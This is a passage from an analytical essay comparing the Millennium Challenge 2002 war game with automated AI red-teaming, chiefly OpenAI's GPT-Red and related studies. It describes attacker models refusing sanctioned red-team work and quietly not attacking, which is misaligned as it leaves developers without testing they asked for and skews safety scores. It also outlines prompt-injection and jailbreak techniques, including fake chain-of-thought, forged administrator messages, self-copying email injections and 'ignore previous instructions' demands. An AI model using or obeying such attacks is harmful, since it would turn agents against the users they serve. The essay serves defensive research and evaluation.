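Nobody in the exercise could change the live troops' timetable. Kernan had about 17 days for the whole live portion and could use the large C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours of it, because the same equipment was needed for the war in Afghanistan. He said that if an enemy had contaminated a landing zone with chemicals, a real commander would have waited or gone somewhere else. Kernan had no extra days and no other training area, so "we basically said he [the enemy] can't do it right now."

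The same timetable led the command to refloat the fleet. *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006) repeats a remark from a newspaper in which General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that if Red killed him on the first day, he could either do nothing for the next 13 days or come back to life and give the organisers 13 more days of experiment. Zenko also told Jones that the command had to refloat the ships if the rest of the exercise depended on them.

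Kernan also gave reasons to doubt the sinking itself. The real ships in the landings had to stay in fixed lanes because of commercial traffic. The simulation then moved the virtual fleet to where the real ships were, within sight of the shore, although the Navy would normally have fought from beyond the horizon. The ships' simulated self-defence systems had been designed for the open sea and began firing on civilian aircraft and shipping, so the staff switched them off. The naval officer's recalculation does not resolve these doubts, because he corrected for air-launched missiles but did not move the fleet out to sea, where many of Red's other weapons might not have reached it.

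However, a reporter at the briefing pointed out that the Navy wanted to be able to fight in crowded coastal waters. Cash did not accept that the exercise had tested this, but he asked why Blue's staff had not foreseen the danger. He had watched both sides and could see the attack coming. The Blue commander also had some sense of it, but his staff, who were relying on the operational net assessment, had none. Cash said of the assessment, "obviously, it failed."

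That admission complicates the usual story that the command ignored the defeat. According to Zenko, officials told the press all 11 major concepts had been validated. But at this briefing Kernan said only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward. He said the net assessment and a related idea, effects-based operations, needed more work.

### Training and testing need different rules

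Kernan's main answer was that Van Riper had mistaken the command's experiment, which tests a hypothesis, for an exercise, in which forces practise what they already know. Kernan said that organisers interfere a little in exercises and that "you definitely do it in experiments."

Scripting does little harm when the aim is practice. A pilot learns to handle an engine failure just as well if the instructor has decided in advance when the engine will fail. But a test of a hypothesis has to allow results that would count against it. Millennium Challenge was meant to test whether Blue could win quickly against an enemy who was trying to stop it. It could no longer do so after 29 July, when the control cell removed that opposition.

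A constraint that makes sense for training can therefore ruin a test. Refloating the fleet let thousands of people train. The Blue commander, B. B. Bell, also learned enough from the defeat that he later set up at least 20 red teams, by his own estimate. Refloating the fleet didn't have to spoil the test either. The command could have recorded the first battle as a loss, moved the virtual ships back over the horizon, turned on their defences and let Red try again. Kernan said he would rather test concepts in simulation, because the staff can stop, reset and repeat.

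The ban on chemical weapons did more damage. It protected the 36-hour slot for the aircraft, which mattered to the paratroopers, but it kept the exercise from showing whether chemicals on a landing zone would force an American commander to wait. That is important information about a concept that depends on speed. The surrender of the two islands had a similar effect. It let Blue's planners practise an assault on a target of manageable size, but it removed the evidence that Blue had too little force for all four. Van Riper allowed that Red's forces might have been too large from the outset, or that the simulation might have left Red with more troops than it should have had.

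Scripting could also manufacture evidence for the concept. Blue's commander cited a planned special forces raid as a success for the net assessment. According to the memo, however, specialists in the control cell had supplied the intelligence for the raid, and staff later "reverse-engineered" a link to the assessment's database. At the September briefing, Cash told a similar story about a commander who had decided, because of the assessment, to send a small force instead of a large one.

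Van Riper rated each restriction by how much it would hurt an assessment of the concept. The repeated changes to the night rules had confused people, but he thought their effect was minimal. He used "very significant" only for the cumulative effect of the scripting and the loss of a thinking enemy who could win. He concluded that the command could present Millennium Challenge only as a training exercise.

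### What GPT-Red may touch

OpenAI built the rules for GPT-Red into the software that runs it. In an indirect prompt injection, according to Wallace and colleagues, the attacker may replace one tool response, such as a search result, or change a few ordinary files, such as a market report the target has downloaded. It may not alter privileged files such as AGENTS.md, where a user keeps standing instructions for a coding agent. The software inserts the attack at a position chosen beforehand, and sometimes limits the attack's length or requires the format the tool would normally return. If the attack replaces an image in a document, the new image must keep the facts the target needs for its original task.

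A jailbreak earns no credit if the attacker supplies the forbidden material and asks the target only to translate or reword it, since the user would learn nothing new. It also earns no credit if no real user would plausibly have the conversation.

Giving invalid attacks zero reward matters because training reinforces any behavior that earns reward, including cheating. Wallace and colleagues say an attacker can win in many ways by editing material a real adversary could never reach, and OpenAI would learn nothing from such wins about the danger from a stranger's web page.

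The limits still exclude some attacks that real people could make. A website's owner can change all of its pages, and an attacker can send an email and then plant a document that appears to confirm it, but GPT-Red is limited to one tool response or a handful of files. A contributor to a shared software project might well be able to edit the standing instructions, which GPT-Red is not allowed to change. The rules also don't cover attacks that depend partly on ordinary software flaws, as the one on ChatGPT Agent did.

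The plausibility rule for jailbreaks probably also excludes a known family of attacks. Other researchers have used automatic search to find strings of text, often meaningless to a reader, that overcome a model's refusals when added to a request. Wallace and colleagues treat these attacks as a separate, complementary method, partly because the search often needs access to the model's internal workings and the strings it finds transfer poorly to other models. That is a fair reason to leave them out of GPT-Red's training, but a target that resists GPT-Red may not resist these attacks.

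GPT-Red also has advantages that a criminal would usually lack, such as seeing the user's message and being able to practise on the target. OpenAI also left out the protections that surround the model in a finished product when it used GPT-Red to compare its models on the scenarios from the 2025 prompt-injection competition. Wallace and colleagues point out that this makes the success rates higher than a real attacker's would be. Staff had similarly switched off the ships' defences, but OpenAI left out the protections deliberately and for every model in the comparison, and it disclosed this.

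The rules are therefore looser than reality in some ways and tighter in others. The looser rules don't make up for the tighter ones, because extra information makes GPT-Red better at the kind of attack it is allowed to make but doesn't reveal weaknesses to other kinds of attack.

OpenAI has also tested GPT-Red under looser rules. In one exercise, GPT-Red attacked a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios and could choose which to attempt next and carry lessons from one to another. It made about as much progress as an untrained GPT-5.5 on the easy tasks, and kept making progress on harder ones where GPT-5.5 stalled. In another test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red was given a description of the agent, a simulation to practise on and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and sell it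 for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three, using a message with forged details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. These results make it less likely that GPT-Red is good only at the game it trained on, although people at OpenAI still picked the target and the goals.

### Rules that stay the same in every run

The most defensible reason for scripting an exercise disappears once a training run is under way, because nobody has a reason to save the target. No paratroopers are waiting for their aircraft, and a defeated model can start again in seconds. OpenAI can record the loss and carry on, as Joint Forces Command needed to do with its fleet.

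Fixed rules also make results comparable. If GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 face the same scenarios under the same limits, a difference in their results is more likely to reflect the models than an official's decision to change the rules. Because the rules are written down, outsiders can also read them and notice what is missing, whereas Van Riper learned many of his rules from messages that arrived during the exercise.

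"The same in every run" needs some qualification. The limits vary between scenarios, and language models perform some of the checks, so two similar attacks could get different rulings. Wallace and colleagues say they assessed the checks qualitatively and found them highly effective. A check that wrongly rejected good attacks would do more harm than one missed score, because the attacker would learn to stop producing attacks of that kind. (Errors in judging whether a valid attack worked are a separate problem.)

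Applying rules consistently also repeats any mistakes in them. A bad rule at Millennium Challenge spoiled one exercise, but a bad rule in a training run affects what both attacker and defender learn in every scenario it governs. Van Riper could resign, complain to Kernan and write 21 pages about what was wrong. An attacker model that meets a bad rule scores zero and tries something else, so the flaw may never be noticed unless a person looks for it.

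### Attackers that refuse to attack

A language model acting as the attacker may also refuse to make attacks that the rules allow. Developers train most models to refuse harmful requests, and a request to write a jailbreak looks like one. In preliminary experiments for *ADVERSA* (2026), GPT-4 refused about 85 per cent of requests to generate attacks. The researchers then trained their own attacker from one of Meta's Llama models. Even that attacker sometimes refused or drifted from its goal in longer conversations, which its training had not covered.

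Most of the attacker models tried in *ATTCK-R* (2026) also refused, in two ways. Sometimes the attacker declined and did not return the structured plan that the software expected, so the run stopped. In other cases it filled in the plan correctly but never wrote a real attack, and the attacker and target exchanged harmless messages. Careful prompting made this second failure rarer, but not rare enough for the models to be usable.

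An attacker that chats politely instead of attacking is a much more dangerous failure than a crashed run, because a crash shows up in the logs, while a long conversation in which the target does nothing wrong looks like a successful defence. If the software counts it as one, the target's score improves because its attacker didn't try. Investigators at the nuclear plants at least knew to suspect that an attacker might go easy.

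Refusals can also appear during training. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one model played both attacker and defender, so its training to refuse carried over into the attacking role. A small Llama model refused in about 25 per cent of sampled attacks, compared with about 7 per cent for a version whose habit of refusing had already been removed. Qwen models did not have this problem, so it depends partly on the attacking model.

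Whether a model refuses also depends on the task. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs in which four models attacked a computer system after being told that the work was authorised penetration testing. None refused because of the content. An earlier draft reported a 42 per cent refusal rate for Claude Sonnet, but an audit traced all 91 supposed refusals to capacity failures in Anthropic's service. Refusal figures can therefore be wrong if nobody reads the logs. Models may be more willing to break into a test machine than to coax out a defamatory article because the first is an ordinary professional job with a recognised name.

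A team can get around an attacking model's refusals by switching to a more willing model, but that model may not be the best attacker. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda of the security firm Dreadnode said that the model directing his firm's attacks sometimes refused legitimate work. Models with strong safety training refused subjects such as self-harm and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Such refusals leave the biggest gaps in testing around the worst harms. Dreadnode therefore used Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as both attacker and judge in a test of Meta's Llama Scout.

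For several of its experiments, OpenAI used an internal "helpful-only" model as the attacker, meaning one without the usual training to refuse. Developers rarely give such models to outsiders, so an independent tester may have to train an attacker, find an open model that cooperates, or ask the developer for help. Asking the developer brings back some of the dependence that the tester was supposed to avoid.

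### What the rules should state

Before attacking a computer network, professional testers agree on "rules of engagement" with the host organisation. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that AI red teams should do the same. They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. None of the AI papers reported a preparation stage before the engagement, and none of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component.

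Published papers are an imperfect guide to practice, because a company may agree detailed rules with its testers and never publish them. The questions about rules of engagement would be the same for a bank, a warship or a chatbot. On this subject, then, there is little force in some researchers' objection that AI differs too much from other software for the older field's methods to fit. Sinha and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that attackers will target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it counts as AI.

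Most of the items below follow their account of what the host and red team should agree on. The points about training, active defences, rule changes and refusals come from the cases above.

- The purpose of the exercise, and whether it is training, a test or both. If it is a test, the rules should say what result would count as failure.
- The enemy that the red team is imitating, with its goals, resources and usual methods, in as much detail as possible.
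- What the attacker may see and change, which defences are switched on, and which realistic attacks the limits exclude.
- Who may change the rules once play has started, on what grounds, and what happens to results from before and after the change.
- The lines that nobody may cross because of the harm to bystanders or live systems, and the legal protection for testers who stay within them.
- What evidence the red team must hand over, who will tell others affected by a flaw, and when the team may publish.
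- For an attacker model, how the software records refusals, crashes and conversations without a real attack, so that none of them counts as a win for the defence.

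## Training an attacker that does not repeat one script

Van Riper's forces were predictable for the last two weeks of Millennium Challenge because the control cell told them what to do. An attacker model can become predictable through its training, which rewards attacks that work. Once the model finds one that works reliably, it may produce little else, which researchers call mode collapse. The people running the training may not notice, because the success rate can stay high. The defender then learns to resist many wordings of the same attack, but a different attack can still get through.

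### Why rewarding success leads to repetition

OpenAI researchers described this problem well before GPT-Red. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of getting attacks from a language model. Asking the model for attacks, perhaps with a few examples, produces varied results, but most of them fail. Training it with reinforcement learning produces attacks that succeed but are nearly identical, because the training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward.

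Suppose an attacker knows two tricks: a fictional story that works 60 per cent of the time and a forged invoice that works 50 per cent of the time. If it uses each trick half the time, 55 per cent of its attempts succeed. That rate rises as it uses the story more often, reaching 60 per cent when it uses only the story. In general, if it uses trick i with probability p_i and that trick works with probability s_i, its average reward is the sum of all the p_i × s_i. Unless two tricks tie for first place, that sum is highest when the attacker uses only the trick with the largest s_i. The developer would like to know about both weaknesses, but the attacker gets no extra reward for finding the second.

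Beutel and colleagues tried to fix this by separating the choice of goals from the writing of attacks. They had a language model produce a long list of goals. One prompt gave two examples of irrelevant additions to an answer, such as telling the user they had won a car, and asked for 200 more. They also turned existing collections of human attacks into goals. Each goal came with its own question for a judge model, so an attacker seeking instructions for hijacking a car received a lower reward if the target explained money laundering instead.

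That spread the attacks over many subjects, but the attacker still relied on a few tactics. The researchers therefore let it make several attempts in a row, showed it the earlier ones, and rewarded attacks that worked and differed from those. They measured difference mainly by style and tactics, because an attacker can change the subject and reuse the same tactic. Beutel and colleagues reported that the attacks still worked and were considerably more varied than those from earlier general methods, though they conceded that diversity is hard to define.

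### One round of GPT-Red's training

GPT-Red's reward for prompt injections includes nothing for novelty. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on its opponents to stop it from repeating itself. A round of self-play goes like this:

1. The software picks a scenario, made up of a conversation and a set of files, and a defender model to play in it.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go, usually the result of a tool call, and a goal that suits the scenario, such as getting the defender to delete every file on the machine. It gives the attacker the goal and some background.
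3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, revises them and submits a final attack. The software discards the practice runs.
4. Automatic checks look for broken rules. An invalid attack scores zero.
5. The software inserts the attack at the chosen place, and the defender carries on from there.
6. The software scores both sides.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models, making the behaviour that scored well more likely.

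In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker earns a reward if its final attack follows the rules and achieves its goal. The defender earns a reward if it ignores the attack and completes the user's task. Both can fail in the same round, since the defender may ignore a planted instruction but still make mistakes in the user's spreadsheet. Requiring the defender to complete the task discourages it from avoiding attacks by refusing to read anything.

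Direct prompt injections are often scored so that one side's win is the other's loss. An ordinary program checks whether the defender revealed the PIN or broke some other instruction. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the answer came to the most harmful one possible. The attacker tries to raise that score and the defender tries to lower it.

A defender that learns can change which trick works best. If it resists the story until the story works only 20 per cent of the time, the attacker does better by switching to the forged invoice. Wallace and colleagues saw this in controlled runs of direct prompt injection, where the attacker's success rate fell when the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. Crude attacks, such as a false claim to override the developer's instructions, appeared before more elaborate ones.

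The researchers also compared the self-play attacker with two attackers that did not learn, one of which could query the defender and revise its draft attacks. Defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and were the most robust on tests they had not seen.

### One defender or many

An attacker that keeps switching attacks may still use only one at a time. In OpenAI's preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often converged on a narrow class of attacks, even though the defender was learning too.

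To fix this, OpenAI added more defenders, especially ones robust to different kinds of attack. If only the story works on one defender and only the invoice works on another, an attacker that always uses the same trick will fail against one of them. It does better by sending a few test messages to find out which defender it is facing. It can do this only because it can query the defender before submitting anything.

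The main evidence that the remedy worked comes from the early run against nine fixed defenders. Attacks often failed to transfer from one defender to another because the attacker had tailored them. But an attacker with nine scripts, one for each defender, would produce the same pattern, and the run did not measure how much the attacks on any one defender varied.

Wallace and colleagues did find strong diversity between attempts, even in the same scenario, but they judged this by reading the attacks. Some of their examples from the direct prompt-injection scenarios are ingenious. One attacker, trying to extract a secret PIN, asked for a search pattern that would confirm the PIN had not leaked, since a correct pattern would contain it. Another tried to exploit models' poor counting by asking for data nested at least 50 levels deep, so that the defender might lose track of the brackets.

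Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers while the defenders stayed fixed. These attackers did well mainly against the defender they had trained on, did worse against unfamiliar ones, and were more likely to collapse. They published no figures for this comparison.

They did publish a comparison of attackers and defenders from different stages of self-play. Later attackers were better than earlier ones at breaking nearly every version of the defender, including the old ones. If the attacker had only adapted to its latest opponent, it should have done worse against earlier ones. This is good evidence of growing skill but weaker evidence of variety, since a single trick that kept getting stronger would also beat all the defenders.

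Some of the variety in OpenAI's attacks came from using several attackers. Its test sets for direct prompt injection include attacks from one run that specialised in imitating the target's reasoning, another in faking overrides of the developer's instructions, and a third in writing short messages with odd formatting or mixed languages. A further set came from an attacker that faced ten strong defenders. Wallace and colleagues wanted one attacker varied enough to make specialists unnecessary, but they still used specialists for at least these test sets.

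### Two experiments with smaller models

Self-RedTeam, the method in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025, revised 2026), has one model play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers the rewritten version. The attacker earns a reward if it gets a harmful answer or tricks the defender into refusing a harmless request. Each side reasons privately before it writes.

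The researchers motivate self-play with a short proof. Suppose a refusal always scores zero for the defender and a harmful answer scores less than zero, so the defender can guarantee itself at least zero by refusing everything. Now suppose the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. If some prompt drew a harmful answer, the attacker could do better by using that prompt, so the game would not be at equilibrium. The defender must therefore be safe against every prompt, at least as measured by the scoring model.

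The proof assumes that the attacker can find and use any prompt, but a collapsed attacker leaves most prompts untried. The researchers also accept that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice, so the proof is a reason to try self-play but doesn't guarantee anything about a particular model.

Their experiments measured variety more directly than OpenAI's did. They used GPT-4o to sort attacks by a list of 35 tactics. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86.3 per cent of its attacks used the same tactic, and it kept writing about disinformation campaigns whatever request it started from. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent. The effective number of tactics, which gives little weight to those the attacker hardly used, rose from 1.9 to 4.6, which is a large improvement but still a small number.

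When the researchers removed the private reasoning, however, self-play produced attacks that were even less varied than those of the attacker with a fixed opponent.

Microsoft's attacker shows how hard it can be to prevent repetition. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained attackers with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same goal. It makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose five of eight attempts use a thriller plot and score 0.9, while three use other ideas and score 0.1. The average is 0.6, so training favours the thriller. Once all eight attempts are thrillers with the same score, the comparison no longer pushes the attacker towards anything else.

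The training produced effective attackers. The best one, which could continue a conversation for up to five turns, got harmful answers from GPT-4.1 on about 90 per cent of the goals in two standard test sets. Models that had been altered to stop refusing requests, but not trained to attack, mostly did far worse. One such version of GPT-4o succeeded on about 12 per cent of goals in conversations of the same length.

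But the trained attacker almost always presented its request as research for a thriller or crime novel. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies based on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's next piece of text is. One rewarded unpredictability at the start of each attack. The other, called OPEFO, rebalanced the training updates to keep entropy steady. They trained three otherwise identical attackers against GPT-4.1 and had each write eight attacks per goal.

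| Training method | Attack success rate over the eight attempts | Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | Difference in meaning (higher is more varied) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No remedy | 83.9% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Reward for entropy | 73.4% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| OPEFO | 83.8% | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The entropy reward improved both measures of variety but lowered the attacker's success rate by about ten percentage points. When the researchers read the attacks, they found that the attacker had replaced the novel with a screenplay, a documentary or a security training course, and was still presenting a harmful request as part of a respectable project. A stronger entropy reward made the text incoherent. OPEFO kept the text coherent, but its attacker still wrote thrillers.

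The remedies failed because they acted on the choice of words, and an attacker can change every word of a thriller while keeping the same strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues blamed the reward, which favours whatever framing works and gives the attacker no reason to look for another. They suggested training against a varied pool of defenders and rewarding new strategies. OpenAI's researchers had tried something similar to the latter in 2024.

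The attacker's narrow range of attacks may also have hurt the defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft trained a small defender alongside the attacker, and it still gave harmful answers to about a quarter of the prompts in DAN, a collection of human-written jailbreaks. A defender trained by a rival method did so for about a tenth. The researchers suspected that their defender had seen too few kinds of attack, although the methods also differed in other ways.

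All three teams found that an attacker tends to collapse into repeating similar attacks when its target stays the same. Their results differ on whether one learning defender is enough to prevent this. Self-RedTeam's attacker kept much of its variety with a single opponent, but OpenAI's single-opponent runs often collapsed, and Microsoft's team also reported narrowing in joint training. Self-RedTeam may have had an advantage because its attacker started each round from a different request and was rewarded for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless. Nobody has compared the three methods on the same models with the same measure of variety.

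The choice of measure matters, since Microsoft's attacker improved on both automatic measures without gaining a new strategy. Sorting attacks by tactic is more informative, but a list of 35 known tactics doesn't cover new ones.

### Attacks that nobody had suggested

OpenAI's best evidence that its attacker can invent attacks is the "fake chain-of-thought" attack, which imitates the text in which a model reasons before it answers. The flag-football injection is an example. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, an early version of the attacker found the technique, which succeeded in more than 95 per cent of attempts on GPT-5.1. GPT-5.6 resists it much better.

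Early in training, GPT-Red wrote little more than demands to ignore previous instructions, so the fake reasoning was a real change of strategy, unlike the move from a novel to a screenplay. Wallace and colleagues say the attack was new when GPT-Red found it, and note that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell discovered it concurrently. The second discovery makes it less likely that the weakness was a quirk of OpenAI's training scenarios. But because people outside OpenAI could find the attack without GPT-Red, the attack is only weak evidence that GPT-Red can find ideas human researchers would miss.

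An attacker that finds a new attack can also start repeating it. The run that specialised in fake reasoning produced enough examples for a test set, and GPT-Red later produced many variations on the idea.

OpenAI had made a similar claim of novelty for an earlier attacker, aimed at the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas web browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how this attacker also learned by reinforcement learning and tested drafts before submitting them. A simulator ran each draft against the browser agent and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. This gave the attacker an advantage over real outside attackers, who cannot see the agent's reasoning.

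Most earlier automated attackers tried to elicit something simple, such as a particular phrase or a single wrong tool call. The Atlas attacker could steer the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead.

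OpenAI said that some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in its human red-team campaign or in outside reports. Comparing the attacker's strategies with ones people found independently is a useful test of novelty, but an attacker could pass it by finding one new strategy and then repeating it. OpenAI gave no figures for how varied the attacks were. It did train updated versions of the agent against the attacker, giving priority to attacks that still worked, which should have made old strategies less effective.

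### The people who write the goals

Nobody tells GPT-Red what to write during training, and either side can win, so the training is not scripted in the strict sense. But people at OpenAI design the scenarios, the kinds of goal and the places where an attack may go, and software selects only from these for each round.

OpenAI builds most of the scenarios from tasks it already uses to train its models. This gives the attacker a wide range of realistic work to disrupt, and the range grows as the models learn to do more. It also concentrates the attacks on work OpenAI has already thought to teach. The attacker's goal in a scenario is typically to leak private data, run untrusted code or delete files. If it noticed a way to do more damage, it would get no reward for pursuing it. Some direct prompt injections give the attacker more choice, because it can win by making the defender break any of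 several instructions.

Human exercises have scenarios too. Joint Forces Command chose the year, the country and the ultimatum for Millennium Challenge, but Van Riper could still decide to strike first and target the fleet. Those decisions embarrassed Blue more than any particular missile did. GPT-Red usually can't make decisions of that kind.

A later finding shows how much the choice of goal can matter. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found self-replicating prompt injections, which get an agent to copy the attack into its own emails or files, where another agent might read it. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, dates the finding to 27 June. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese news report that quotes OpenAI's post, the company had added a requirement that each injection make the target repeat it where others could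 see it, so the attacker did not come up with the idea of copying.

The attacker then found ways to meet the requirement. One email asked the agent to reply in Spanish and to end each reply with the full email, supposedly to help a scheduling system. The agent complied, so its reply carried the instructions to the next reader. In another case, a false system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and copy the attack into a file. All of this happened in simulation, and Cross points out that OpenAI's examples show one agent copying the attack, not a chain of agents passing it on.

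GPT-Red might never have produced a self-copying attack under its old goals, because self-copying would have earned no extra reward. OpenAI now includes self-copying among the goals it uses to train future models. This should help against self-copying attacks, but someone will still have to identify other dangers.

A language model could write more of the goals, as it did for Beutel and colleagues. But the goals themselves might then become repetitive, because a model asked for 200 goals may produce 200 versions of a few ideas, and people still choose the examples it starts from. Real attackers are another source of ideas. OpenAI said it could feed techniques it saw them use into the Atlas training loop. This would bring in ideas from people OpenAI did not choose, but only after those people had started using them.

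## Dividing the work between people and machines

People still choose GPT-Red's goals, but they may not need to write many of the attacks. Three studies have compared human and automated attackers, and their results conflict. OpenAI's attacker model easily beat the people who entered a public contest. In another contest, people beat an automated search. In a set of hacking puzzles, users who automated their attacks succeeded more often than those who typed them by hand. Much of the conflict comes from differences in whom the studies counted as the human side and how many tries each side had.

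### GPT-Red against the contestants

The contest behind OpenAI's figures took place in late 2025 on the website of Gray Swan, a security company. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000. They planted instructions in emails, files and web pages, and succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model.

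OpenAI later built an internal copy of the contest and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1, one of the 13 models. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios and people in 13 per cent. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

GPT-Red had its usual access to the target, including repeated queries, full responses and often text probabilities. The contestants shared some of these advantages. They could try an attack, read the response and revise the attack before asking for a verdict. They also saw the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly what they had to make the target do, down to the details of the tool call.

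But they did not get the probabilities and did not know which model they were attacking, because the website disguised the names. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, they also had to convince a judge that the target's final reply gave no sign of the attack. If OpenAI's copy checked only for the harmful action, GPT-Red had an easier task. GPT-5.1 was also added to the contest late and received fewer attempts than the other models.

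The 13 per cent is harder to interpret than the 84 per cent. Gray Swan saved up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of a model with a scenario, and 109 of the saved attacks had worked on GPT-5.1. Twelve scenarios could supply at most 12 × 9 = 108, so contestants must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios. That is 32 per cent of the total, and a larger share of the scenarios in which they faced GPT-5.1. Unless OpenAI copied an unusual selection of scenarios, 13 per cent cannot be the share in which at least one contestant broke the model.

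The human success rate is more likely to be an average over individual attacks. Wallace and colleagues say they compared average success rates, and report that GPT-5.5 roughly matched people when it had to submit a single attack without querying the target. If the average includes attacks that people wrote for other models, it understates human ability further, because attacks that worked on weak models in the contest seldom worked on strong ones. For example, none of the saved attacks on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5.

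GPT-Red's 84 per cent is still a very strong result. Even if the contestants together broke three times as many scenarios as OpenAI's figure implies, GPT-Red alone would have broken about twice as many as they did. GPT-5.5 did much better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still, so both practice on the target and training as an attacker seem to help.

The test covers only part of a red team's work, though, because the organisers had already chosen the user's task, the harmful action and where the attack would go. People may be better at inventing scenarios, as Wallace and colleagues warn, but this test gave them little chance to show it.

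### A crowd against one search

For *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) held a contest to test published defences against prompt injection. More than 500 people competed for $20,000. The researchers compared the contestants with an automated search in 29 scenarios. The search kept a pool of attacks and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to improve a selection of them. Another model scored the new versions from one to ten, and the scores guided the next round.

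At least one person succeeded in every scenario. The search succeeded in 69 per cent, with up to 800 queries for each.

That comparison favours the crowd, because up to several hundred people tried a given scenario, each starting afresh, while the search ran only once. If each run had an independent 69 per cent chance of success in every scenario, at least one of two runs would succeed in about 90 per cent of scenarios (1 − 0.31²), and at least one of four in about 99 per cent. In practice, repeating the search would help less than this, because a scenario in which one run fails is probably harder than average. Nasr and colleagues still expect the search to benefit significantly from several runs. It usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so a fresh start might help more than a longer run.

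The search looks better when compared with individuals. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 per cent of them, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two people.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet rely entirely on automated attacks. That was fair at the time, but their search used a general-purpose model with no special training for these attacks, and they noticed no completely new strategies in its output. Their result is weaker evidence about an attacker like GPT-Red, which has had as much reinforcement learning as some of OpenAI's main models.

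### Scripts against typing

The security firm Dreadnode runs Crucible, a website where users solve puzzles by attacking chatbots. A typical puzzle is to make the chatbot reveal a hidden string of text. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles between February 2024 and March 2025. It treated each user's work on one puzzle as a single case. Users solved the puzzle in 69.5 per cent of cases with automation and 47.6 per cent of cases without it.

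"Automation" here mostly meant a person using a script. Of the 347 cases that involved automation, 187 also included manual work. The purely automated cases succeeded 76.9 per cent of the time, and the mixed ones 63.1 per cent.

An automated attack can continue long after most people would have given up. One script attacked a chatbot guarding a database table called "concessions". After 613 failures, the script asked for "confessions" and described the query as safe and permitted. The chatbot replied that it could not allow the request, then printed the contents of the table. On another puzzle, someone working by hand got the secret on the twelfth try by asking for the answer to a riddle.

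The automated and manual groups differed in more than their tools. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, and manual sessions averaged eight. The first step in sorting was to label sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. The manual group therefore includes many people who tried briefly and left, while the automated group contains people who could program and cared enough to write code for the task.

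Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that users had little reason to automate puzzles they could solve in minutes. This may also explain why people who succeeded by hand were about five times as fast, by the median, as those who automated. Some of the 22-point gap probably comes from skill and determination, and some comes from the number of attempts. Making more attempts is a real advantage of automation, since a script can keep trying after a person would get bored and stop.

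| Study | Human side | Automated side | Human success | Automated success |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Wallace and colleagues | Probably an average over individual attacks | GPT-Red, with repeated queries | 13% | 84% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Everyone in the contest, counted as one attacker | One run of a search, up to 800 queries | 100% | 69% |
| Mulla and colleagues | One user working by hand on one puzzle | One user with automation, sometimes mixed with work by hand | 47.6% | 69.5% |

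These results are compatible. Automation outperforms a typical person or a typical human attack, but a large group of people can outperform one run of an ordinary search. None of the studies compared a large group of skilled people with an attacker as strong as GPT-Red, giving both the same access and the same target.

Ordinary hacking shows a similar pattern. A December 2025 study by Stanford and Gray Swan, summarised in Gray Swan's *Latest News*, found that purpose-built AI agents could outperform most human security professionals. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, August 2026) reported that teams using AI were faster on a set of hacking challenges, but the top human team solved more of them. Breaking into a network takes different skills from deceiving a language model, so these results are only indirect evidence.

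### The vending machine

GPT-Red's attack on the vending machine in OpenAI's office was closer to real conditions than the contest rerun. Andon Labs had built Vendy, the agent that ran the machine. Vendy talked to customers on Slack, tracked stock, changed prices and ordered products.

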